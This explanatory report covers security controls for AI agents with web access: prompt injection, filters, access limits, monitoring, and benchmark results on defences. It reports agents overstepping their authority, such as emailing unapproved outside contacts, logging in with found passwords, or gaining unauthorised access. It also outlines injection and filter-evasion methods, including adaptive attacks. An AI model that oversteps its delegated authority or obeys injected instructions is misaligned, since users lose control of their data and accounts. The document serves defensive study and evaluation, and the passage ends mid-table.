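# Security controls for AI agents with open internet access: filtering, access limits and monitoring

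## AI agents on the open internet, their risks and the kinds of control

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that takes many steps towards a goal by itself. A chatbot without tools only returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent can search the web, open pages, run code, fill in forms and send messages, often through its user's accounts. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) distinguishes agents by control, because the model directs its own process instead of following a fixed script. The term has no settled definition, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. The term covers assistants that connect to other services, browsing agents on the open web, and coding agents on a programmer's machine.

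Live internet access exposes an agent to text that anyone could have written and gives it many places to act. Operators respond by filtering what the agent reads, limiting what it can reach, setting permissions for what it does, and monitoring it. The effectiveness of each control depends considerably on how the agent works.

### One task, step by step

The model only takes in and produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around it that passes the model its inputs and can run or block its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in which the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents are built around the same loop.

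Suppose an office manager asks an agent to find out what three suppliers charge for a certain printer and save the prices in a spreadsheet. The harness assembles a prompt containing the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and, at the end, the manager's request. Software turns this text into tokens, numbers that stand for words or parts of words, and the model produces new tokens in reply. The reply might contain a short plan (search for the printer, open each supplier's page, copy the price) and then a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a named tool, in this case a web search.

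So far nothing has happened outside the model. The harness runs the search, appends the results to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The model then outputs a request for the first supplier's page, which the harness fetches and appends too, so the prompt now contains text from both the manager and the supplier. The model next requests the second page, and later outputs a command that writes a row in the spreadsheet, which the harness runs. The cycle ends when the model outputs a message to the user without another tool call.

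A single request to Codex can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the one before. Text from a web page read at the third step is therefore still in the prompt at the thirtieth, unless the prompt has grown too long for the model and the harness has replaced it with a condensed version.

An agent's actions pass through the harness, so it is a natural place to check, log and refuse them, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. But OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states that a harness does not by itself isolate anything. In Codex, for example, the built-in command-line tool runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits which files, systems and networks an agent can reach. Tools that a user adds from other providers run outside the sandbox and must enforce their own limits.

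### Instructions and data in one stream

The developer, the manager and the supplier have different rights to tell the agent what to do, but the model receives their words as one sequence. Microsoft (2025), in an account of its own defences, describes this step as concatenation, in which the harness joins the text of the web page to the user's prompt and passes the result to the model. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens", and that models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from.

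Codex labels each item in a prompt with a role, such as developer or user, to indicate how much weight the item should have. The labels are part of the same input as everything else, and no separate mechanism enforces them. Whether the model gives each item the indicated weight depends on its training.

Many websites keep their records in databases that take SQL commands, and for years attackers could type commands into a web form and have the database run them. Programmers eventually fixed this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the contents of a form as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have a similar fix because they don't handle data and instructions separately. A model predicts the next token from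 all the text so far. Developers can train it to favour some instructions over others, or mark which part of the prompt is data, but in his view they are trying to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

David C therefore prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its privileges for them. Engineers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but he argues that a language model is inherently confusable. Its operators can therefore only reduce the likelihood of it being tricked and the resulting damage, and should keep it out of any system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

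OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) is more hopeful about the models themselves. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human employee does, though such a model could still sometimes be fooled. Companies cap the refunds that customer service staff can grant because even sensible people are sometimes deceived, and OpenAI recommends the same kind of limit for agents.

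### Indirect prompt injection

An attacker can exploit the single stream without direct access to the agent. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file so that an agent reading it obeys the attacker instead of its user. For instance, the second supplier's page, which the manager may never look at, might contain instructions for visiting agents to record a false price or to send a file from the manager's folder to an outside address.

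The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when Willison named it after SQL injection. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker would be the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection and gave the first systematic description of it. When an application retrieves outside text, an attacker with no access to the application can place instructions where it is likely to find them. They compared processing such text to running a stranger's program, and demonstrated attacks on existing systems, including Bing's chat assistant. They also described a near-future assistant that would read email, look up personal data and send messages. Assistants of this kind are now sold as products.

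Microsoft counts any input that an attacker can partly control as a route for prompt injection, including shared documents, tool output and images as well as web pages. It also notes that text goes into a prompt to influence the output, and that an injection becomes a security problem only when this influence leads to something like a leak or an unwanted action. This explains much of the difficulty of filtering. For example, a supplier's page might say "for current prices, see the trade list", which an agent should follow, but a hostile instruction can have the same grammar. According to OpenAI, the most effective attacks now resemble the scams used on people, so recognising one is much like recognising a lie, often without the context needed to detect it.

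The agent's cycle makes these risks greater than they were for chatbots. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) note in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents* that every round is another opportunity for hostile text to enter and for an earlier error to grow. Many agents also keep notes between sessions, so an injected instruction that gets into those notes can affect an unrelated task later.

### Overstepping with no attacker involved

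An agent can do harm even when every page it reads is trustworthy. If the third supplier shows its prices only to registered customers, the agent might try to answer the manager's request by opening an account in the company's name or logging in with a password it found in the shared folder, although the manager asked for neither. Díaz and colleagues give a more mundane example, in which a user asks an agent to email Mike about a project and it sends confidential information to the wrong Mike.

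Giving an agent access to a payment system does not authorise it to make every payment the system would accept. OpenAI's guide for enterprises gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that processing can continue. The vendor may be approved and the sum may be within the limit, but renewal means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. An employee would probably have asked someone, and conventional software would have stopped because it had no rule for the situation.

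Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a feature of the company's coding agent, sorts dangerous actions by cause. The agent may be overeager and go further than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a private one. It may follow instructions that someone has injected. The model may also be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic said at the time that it did not see this in practice. Only injection involves an attacker and hostile text that a filter could detect. A scan of everything the agent has read may find nothing suspicious when an overeager agent logs in with a password it found.

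This second failure can persist in more capable models. They make fewer errors, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, but they are also better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody had thought to write down. The problem has also arisen in practice. Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

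### The lethal trifecta

An agent is at risk of data theft by prompt injection when it has what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

An email assistant has all of these almost by definition. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot, which reads new messages from any sender, searches the inbox for context, and sends replies. Anyone who knows the address can send text that the model will read. A stranger's message could contain instructions to gather sensitive emails and forward them, and each step would use a permission that the user had granted for a good reason.

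Removing any one of the capabilities breaks the attack chain. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that the assistant could process mail only from trusted senders, see only part of the inbox, or write only to approved recipients. These limits make the assistant less useful. If it processes mail only from trusted senders, for example, it can't help a business with messages from new customers.

Agents on the open web generally have two of the capabilities from the start. Their job requires reading pages by unknown authors, and Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as a possible way to send data out. Private data is therefore the most practical thing to withhold, and some developers offer a "logged out" mode in which the agent browses without the user's credentials.

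The test is narrow, though, because an agent that holds no secrets can still delete files or place an order. OpenAI uses a broader pair of terms from conventional security engineering. An attacker needs a *source*, which is a way to influence the system, and a *sink*, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data or spending money. This scheme still assumes an attacker, so it would not cover the invoice agent and its subscription.

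### Where each control acts

In the printer task, a content filter would check a supplier's page after the harness fetches it and before its text enters the prompt. Such a filter blocks or flags material using keywords, lists or a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as hostile and harmless. Some developers let the page through but mark it to help the model distinguish it from the user's instructions.

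Access limits apply where the agent's tools run. A sandbox confines the agent's commands to certain files and systems, and egress control determines what traffic may leave. An allowlist names the only sites, tools or actions permitted. Three websites and one folder would be enough for this task, so the principle of least privilege means granting access to nothing else. These limits apply whatever the cause of the problem. Anthropic observes that if passwords never enter the sandbox, nothing can leak them from it, whether the attempt began with an attacker, a careless user or the model.

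Permissions apply after the model requests an action and before the system executes it. Díaz and colleagues describe a "policy engine" that intercepts each tool call and then allows it, blocks it or prompts the user for a decision. One of their sample rules blocks any purchase above $500 and requires confirmation between $100 and $500. Another blocks outgoing email when the agent has just processed data from a suspicious source.

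Monitors check an agent's behaviour over a run. A live monitor can stop an action before it takes effect, while an offline monitor reviews the records after the run ends. David C recommends keeping enough logs to spot suspicious activity, partly because attackers usually need several attempts and failed tool calls may reveal the early ones.

### Deterministic and probabilistic controls

Controls in these positions also differ in the kind of assurance they give. Microsoft defines a probabilistic defence as one that reduces the likelihood of an attack but may miss some instances, and a deterministic defence as one that guarantees by design that a particular attack will fail, even if the model behaves unpredictably. Classifiers and the model's own training are probabilistic. An egress rule that permits only three websites is deterministic, because ordinary software outside the model blocks every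 other site, whatever the model has read.

Keyword filters are guaranteed to catch only the words on their list, and an attacker can use others. They are easy to misclassify as deterministic controls because they always give the same text the same verdict. David C warns against this approach because an instruction can be rephrased in endless ways. Microsoft calls deterministic detection of injections an open research problem.

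Probabilistic controls are weak against attackers who can keep trying. Vendors of filtering products often advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, but Willison replies that in web security 95% "is very much a failing grade". Deterministic rules can fail because they don't account for context. Emailing a summary of a document may be what the user wanted or it may be theft, and Díaz and colleagues concede that the two are hard to distinguish with a static rule. They conclude that agents need both firm limits on the worst outcomes and models to judge unforeseen cases. User approval adds human judgement, but people who see many requests tend to approve them without checking.

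A guarantee also covers only what it states. OpenAI suggests that security teams look at an agent's "effective blast radius", the harm still possible when all the controls are working. If the printer agent is confined to three suppliers' websites and one folder, it cannot send the manager's files to a stranger, but it might still send them to a supplier.

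## What theory says a content filter can guarantee

Software can check exactly whether a website is on a list. Filtering content is harder, because the filter must judge what a text means or what it will make a model do. Several researchers have tried to prove how well any filter could do this. Their results are mostly negative and easy to overstate, since each proof covers particular filters under particular assumptions. For someone who runs an agent, simple arithmetic about rare and repeated attacks probably matters more than these proofs.

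### Filtering a model's output by meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) separates syntactic checks, which look for a given pattern in a string, from semantic checks, which judge what the string means. A keyword list is a syntactic check. Software can verify that a text passes it, but the text may still carry a forbidden meaning. The paper's two main proofs concern semantic checks.

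One argument that no filter can be perfect rests on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. The theorem shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Language models read and write programs, so a filter that had to decide whether each program would behave acceptably would face an undecidable problem. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that it does not technically apply to real ones. The theorem also rules out only a filter that is right about every program. Antivirus software has always had the same limit, and people still find it useful.

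The other proof holds for outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can encode its output in any way the user describes, and that the user may have a decoding key that the filter lacks. It also assumes that a forbidden text is still forbidden when encoded, which is reasonable because the recipient ends up with the same content. Suppose the filter permits some outputs and forbids others. For any permitted output, some encoding turns a forbidden text into exactly that output. The filter has no way to detect whether the user has the key, so it must forbid that output too. Because this applies to every permitted output, the filter must either block everything or allow everything.

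The proof describes a worst case for a filter that sees only the model's output. It does not cover filters on the input, filters that see input and output together, or methods that read the model's internal states. An operator can also avoid this worst case by allowing only outputs from a pre-approved list, though this makes the model much less useful.

The setting also differs from indirect prompt injection. Glukhov and colleagues consider a user who wants forbidden material from a model, whereas the user of a hijacked agent is the victim. Their result applies best to an agent's outgoing messages, where the attacker is the recipient and may have the key to decrypt them. It has no bearing on whether a filter can recognise a supplier's page as hostile. They recommend treating the matter as a security problem and controlling access according to which users and sources are trustworthy.

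### Filters that run faster than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about filtering incoming text in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They assume that a filter should take less compute to run than the model it protects. Otherwise the operator could use a model built like the filter instead, and someone would have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

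Ball and colleagues prove that for any source of sufficiently varied harmless prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, encrypted messages that are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to open. Only the model has enough time to open the puzzle.

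Cryptographers commonly assume that such puzzles exist. The weaker point is that the theorem establishes only that a vulnerable model exists. The model in the proof solves hidden puzzles and follows the instructions inside because its designers built it to. Ball and colleagues accept that this behaviour may be contrived, but reply that contrived flaws have become real before. In 2016, a weakness that experts had considered a theoretical edge case let attackers steal over $60 million from smart contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain platform. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the theorem applies to the models people use.

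A companion theorem covers output filters, including ones that run for longer than the model. For any model, Ball and colleagues construct a second model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's. Harm here depends on an output's real-world effects, which neither the model nor the filter can look up. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Many of the actions that worry an agent's operator, such as deleting a shared folder, are easy to recognise as harmful.

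The theorem on prompts does not cover a filter as large as the model it protects, but such a filter is another language model processing hostile text. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that prompt injection can manipulate a model that acts as a judge. They would use such a model only where the system strictly limits its inputs and decisions. For example, the system could give it a proposed change of plan in a structured form and ask whether the change is malicious.

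### Claims about every possible guardrail

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes the strongest claim, that for any set of guardrails there are prompts that will evade it. Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), bases this on an adaptation of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

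For any checker, Vassilev constructs a true statement that the checker cannot verify, about the length of the shortest program that could print a given prompt. This is narrower than his conclusion that some prompt will get past any filter, because a filter doesn't need to know this length to block the prompt. A filter that refused every prompt would be useless but would stop every attack, so the conclusion cannot hold for all filters. The step from an unverifiable statement to a prompt that gets through is Vassilev's interpretation, though it may well be correct for any filter that people would want to use. He supports it more persuasively with an informal argument that human language is ambiguous and a finite set of rules cannot anticipate every way of phrasing a request.

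*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a limit on wrappers that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Such a wrapper cannot simultaneously be continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites), leave every safe prompt unchanged, and make every unsafe prompt safe, though it can have any two of these properties. The conflict arises at the border between safe and unsafe prompts, because a continuous wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged must also leave the border cases next to them unchanged. The proof does not cover ordinary blocking filters, which are not continuous because they can block one page and allow a nearly identical one.

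### When the text cannot settle the question

David C's comparison with SQL injection suggests a different limit, which comes from how models process text. In one of David C's examples, recruitment software uses a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. This attack does at least put an instruction where only data should be. Software that could reliably separate instructions from data, as parameterised queries do for databases, would solve the problem.

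Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that separation would not be enough. They describe an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. Claims like this are normal in email, and what matters is whether they are true. A defence that ignored all of them would also ignore the true ones.

The proof compares a situation where the approval is real with one where an attacker has made it up. The two look identical to the agent, so it must act with the same probability, q, in both. It then carries out the attack with probability q and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − q. These error rates add up to 100%, so a cleverer agent or filter with the same information can only lower one by raising the other.

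This is the most useful of the negative results for agents. It requires no cryptography or specially built model, and it suggests a remedy, which is for the agent to get more information by asking the user, checking the company's records, or demanding a cryptographic signature. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that their theorem does not show that indistinguishable pairs always exist, because that depends on what a given agent can verify. If the printer agent needs only a number from each page, the harness can discard the rest of the text, and a hostile page can then do little except give a false price.

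OpenAI arrived at a similar view by comparing attacks on its own products with social engineering, meaning scams that target people. The industry often recommends "AI firewalling", in which an intermediary classifies each input as hostile or normal before the agent sees it. According to OpenAI, these systems usually miss fully developed attacks. Outside researchers reported one such attack in 2025. It resembled a routine email about a company restructuring and worked in half of the tests. Trained employees resist most scams, and OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's safety training likewise defeats most of the attacks the company knows of.

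Xiang and colleagues argue that even a theoretically perfect model could not resolve some ambiguous cases without asking a human. For example, a web page may recommend installing a software package to fix an error. The package could be helpful or compromised, and the researchers observe that people often follow such advice without checking it.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Let π be the share of pages that are hostile, r the share of hostile pages that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless pages that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are true, known as the precision, is then

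precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose an organisation's agents read 1,000,000 pages, of which 100 are hostile, and the filter catches 99% of hostile pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile pages | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless pages | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are true, a precision of just under 1%. Precision would stay below 1% even if the filter caught all 100 hostile pages. Reducing false positives helps much more. Precision rises to 9% with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000 for half of the alarms to be true.

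In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small office network that generates a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector flagged every intrusion record, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean that only two thirds of its alarms were real. Axelsson also cited research on operators in places like power stations and paper mills, suggesting that most people will have stopped trusting an alarm by the time it is wrong half the time.

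Developers can easily miss the problem because their test sets contain so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of systems that look for signs of hijacking in an agent's records. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied the share. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested would raise about twelve false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions were under attack. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, report that the precision of one filter on incoming text falls from 89% when one input in ten is hostile to 7% when one in a thousand is.

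How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person has to review each flagged page, they will see about a hundred harmless pages for every hostile one and will probably stop looking carefully. If the harness skips flagged pages, the agent loses 1% of the harmless web, which would hardly affect a comparison of printer prices. Longer tasks are affected more. If the filter's errors are independent, an agent that needs 100 harmless pages has a 63% chance of losing at least one. The errors often aren't independent, because filters tend to flag harmless text about security, so an agent researching that subject could lose far more than 1% of its sources.

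The table also shows that only one of the 989,902 pages that passed is hostile. That proportion is reassuring only if attacks arrive at random, because an attacker who discovers which page got through can publish more like it.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Reducing p to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%. The 100 attempts could be 100 different pages aimed at one agent, or one page that 100 agents visit, since the attacker may need only one agent to comply.

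Real attempts are seldom independent. A filter that always gives the same text the same verdict will block every repeat of a text it has blocked once, so only new texts count as further attempts. Agents also differ in how vulnerable they are. If 10% of attempts succeed against one agent in ten and none succeed against the other nine, the average success rate is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds against a randomly chosen agent is only about 10%.

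Repeated attacks can succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on that model, now an old one, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred.

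*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the shape of such curves mathematically. For any single prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over prompts of very different difficulty, it can shrink only as a power law, which is much slower, because attempts on the hard prompts keep failing after the easy ones have succeeded. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) adds that in a finite set of prompts, the hardest one eventually determines the curve, and the decline becomes exponential again. A security team that has measured ten attempts therefore can't safely extrapolate to ten thousand.

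Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts, because they learn. In an experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, a fixed set of emails got an assistant to send a message without its user's permission in 0.67% of cases. When another model wrote the emails and revised them after feedback, it succeeded in 96.7% of cases. Persistence explains only part of the increase, since the attacking model's first email worked 61.4% of the time. The value of p depends on the attacker's skill as well as the defence, so a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks does not limit how often a better attacker could succeed.

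### Raising the cost of an attack

Filters are still useful because they increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. If a model obeys 5% of the hostile pages it reads, that is about 20 attempts. A filter that blocks 99% of hostile pages before the model reads them raises the average to about 2,000. This assumes that the filter and the model fail independently, but a well-written attack may get past both. Even so, many attackers would give up or look for an easier target.

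NIST's June 2026 announcement of Vassilev's proof presents a realistic goal for developers, which is to keep looking for new attacks, update their guardrails against each one, and plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev hopes that finding a new exploit will eventually cost more than attackers can afford, and he notes that his proof doesn't show them how to find one. David C also sees value in measures that make attacks harder, but warns buyers to beware of any product whose vendor claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

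The economics depend on attackers losing something with each failed attempt. An attacker who can run a copy of the filter privately can fail thousands of times unnoticed, then use only the attack that works. Willison (2026) accepts that training has made newer models much harder to attack, but points out that 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail. Even for an attacker of the same skill, 6,000 independent failures in a row show only that the success rate is probably below about 1 in 2,000. Willison still advises against any production system in which a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

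### Reading as a way to send data

A filter on incoming pages can prevent a leak only by catching the injection that would start it. Stopping data on its way out is an older problem. In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the "confinement problem" of letting a program work on someone's private data while making sure that it passes nothing to anyone else. He observed that closing the obvious outputs is not enough, because channels that exist for another purpose, such as the bill a service sends for its work, can also carry information.

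Reading the web is a channel of this kind. An agent fetches a page by sending a request to whoever runs the site, and it searches by sending words to the search company. Both receive whatever the agent puts in the request, so a tool that its developer thinks of as read-only can also send data out. OpenAI therefore counts following a link among the sinks that an attacker can use. When ChatGPT is about to open a link that would transmit something it learned in the conversation, a check either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

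Glukhov and colleagues showed that if an agent can re-encode what it sends and the recipient can decode it, inspecting the outgoing text alone cannot establish that it is harmless. An allowlist of destinations blocks traffic to all other sites, so the problem remains only for the approved ones. Information-flow control tracks which data came from a private source and restricts where it may go.

### Overstepping with no hostile text

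When an agent oversteps its task without any hostile input, a filter on incoming text has no attack to detect. The share π of hostile pages is then zero, so every alarm is false, whatever the detection rate.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured something close to this in 100 scenarios without an attacker. In each, an agent received an email with two requests from a colleague of its user. The agent had permission for one request, such as updating an internal tracker. The other required writing to an outside contact, which the user had not approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the contact in 6 of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 and GPT-5.2 in 65. When the user had stated that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

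In a related test, agents received requests that fell outside the kind of work the user had delegated. The three models tested carried out 30% to 36% of these requests when they had no earlier examples, and 7% to 25% after they had handled some legitimate requests.

The emails in the first test looked like ordinary office emails. An agent with broader permissions would have been right to carry out both requests, so a filter that examines only the emails has no basis for blocking them. To catch the mistake, a check would have to compare the agent's proposed action with what its user has authorised.

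## Controlled tests of keyword filters and classifiers

Researchers measure how often existing filters catch existing attacks by planting hostile text in simulated inboxes, web pages and software projects, giving an agent ordinary work to do there, and counting how often the attacker succeeds. Some filters do well against fixed attacks, but most fail once somebody revises the attacks to get past them. The filter that holds out best also stops the agent from finishing much of its legitimate work. Anthropic reports far lower attack success rates for its own products, which combine filters with models trained to resist injection, though it ran many of those tests itself.

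### How each kind of filter works

The simplest filter checks each fetched page against a list of words and patterns, such as phrases from known attacks or odd formatting like invisible characters. It is fast and costs almost nothing, and the operator can see exactly why it blocked a page. But attackers can avoid the listed words, and innocent pages may contain them.

Website lists block sites earlier, before the harness fetches anything from them. Security companies sort websites into categories, such as news, gambling or malware, and score their reputation on evidence like past reports of fraud. The harness looks up each address and refuses to open sites in a forbidden category or with a poor score. This keeps an agent away from sites that already have a bad reputation, but it doesn't help when the hostile text is on a reputable site, and many reputable sites publish text by strangers.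 In the printer task, a supplier with an excellent reputation might let anyone post a product review, which the agent would read along with the price.

To build a classifier, developers collect examples of attacks and of harmless text, then train a small language model to score how closely a new text resembles the attacks. Many of these classifiers are versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. One version of PromptGuard, a widely used detector, has only 86 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so it can check every page an agent reads.

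The operator of a classifier has to choose a threshold for flagging text. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless pages, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Small classifiers also tend to process a text without its context, and their input usually doesn't include the user's request.

A second language model can act as a judge. The harness sends it the text with a question, such as whether the text is meant to override the agent's instructions, and blocks the text if the answer is yes. A judge can take the user's request into account and recognise phrasings that nobody has listed. It is slower and more expensive than a small classifier, and attackers can manipulate it with hostile text too.

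The last kind of filter examines the model's activations instead of the text. Activations are numbers the model computes as it processes a page, and they partly encode how it is interpreting what it reads. Developers can record the activations for hostile and harmless pages and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart. A probe adds little computation because the model computes the activations anyway, but it requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't build one. Developers also use classifiers to judge an agent's proposed actions, which is a separate control with different errors.

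### A benchmark for hijacked agents

Many later tests use an environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AgentDojo*. It simulates an office workspace, a messaging service, a bank and a travel agency. The first version had 97 harmless tasks, such as paying a bill or reserving a hotel, and 27 goals for the attacker, such as transferring money to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with each goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as in an email or web page that the agent has to read for its task.

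Ordinary software scores each run by checking, for example, whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model for this because an attack that fools the agent might also fool the scorer. They report how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. The first measure shows how much a filter reduces the agent's usefulness.

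Without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, succeeded in roughly half of cases. Debenedetti and colleagues then added a small classifier from the security company Protect AI, which read every tool result and ended the run if it flagged one. This cut the attack success rate to 8%, but the classifier flagged so much harmless text that the agent became much less useful. The share of tasks it completed under attack fell from 50% to 21%, though some of that loss was unavoidable with this design because the run ended even when the classifier was right.

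Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops one particular attack but fails against others, so they intended other researchers to keep adding attacks to their benchmark. Several teams nevertheless presented success against the supplied attacks as evidence that their defences worked. The benchmark had grown to more than 900 combinations of task and attack by the time of *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to compare 13 models from six providers.

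### Chat filters in front of a coding agent

AgentDojo gives agents a set of simple tools built for the test, whereas coding agents have a command line, which lets them do almost anything the computer allows. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on 40 long tasks, such as fixing a bug or deploying an application, each in an isolated container. They wrote 56 attacks with goals ranging from stealing credentials to disabling a project's safety checks, and hid them in the files, settings and command output that an agent would come across. The attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across 19 models and 26,220 runs without a defence.

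Nguyen and colleagues then compared five defences on a deliberately hard subset of 20 attacks and up to ten tasks. Two of the defences were guard models, Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which developers often recommend as ready-made input filters. The harness first sent untrusted text to the guard, which checked it for attempts to override instructions or cause malicious behaviour. If the guard flagged the text, the agent received only a notice that the input had been blocked.

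The other three defences changed the text or the agent's instructions instead of blocking anything. One had a model rewrite each text in neutral, factual language. Another put labels, called delimiters, around each text to mark where untrusted material began and ended. The last told the agent in its instructions that only the user's original request counted, and repeated this after every result.

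| Defence | Attack success rate on the hard subset |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.8% |
| Neutral rewriting | 41.9% |
| Delimiters | 25.7% |
| Hardened instructions | 14.3% |

The guard models stopped only about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The models were trained to recognise harmful content in conversations, but many of the attacks in this subset asked for small changes to a project's settings, which wouldn't look offensive in a chat. This result is good evidence against using a chat-safety model as an injection filter, but weaker evidence about classifiers trained on injections.

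Telling the model what to ignore worked much better, but the side effects were unpredictable. Hardened instructions raised the task completion rate by 42 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and lowered it by 17 points for Gemma 3 12B. Delimiters lowered it by 18 points for Gemma and about 4 for GPT-4o-mini. Rewriting made two of the five models slightly easier to attack.

For four of the five models, Nguyen and colleagues ran the three prompt-based defences on only seven of the ten tasks, so the rows in the table don't all cover the same cases. GPT-4o-mini classified each attack as successful or not, and in a sample that people also labelled, it missed 24 of the 60 hijacked runs. The sample included extra cases on which different judges had disagreed, so the error rate over all runs is probably lower. These problems make the difference between the two guard models meaningless, but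 they seem too small to explain the gap between 44% and 14%.

The rates also depend on the harness. Nguyen and colleagues replayed attacks that had succeeded in their simple research harness in the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex, using the same models. Only 102 of 456 succeeded again. Companies using either product can therefore expect lower rates than INFUSE reports, at least for these attacks.

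### Attackers who revise their attacks

The attacks in INFUSE were fixed texts that nobody revised when a defence stopped them. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and revises the attack until it works or the budget runs out. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

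Four of the twelve defenses were filters. Protect AI's detector, PIGuard and PromptGuard are small classifiers based on BERT, while Model Armor is a commercial service from Google. Nasr and colleagues attacked them on 80 test cases from AgentDojo. An automated attacker could make up to 800 attempts at each case, and after every attempt it received the result and the filter's score. The table shows the results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

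| Filter | Harmless tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
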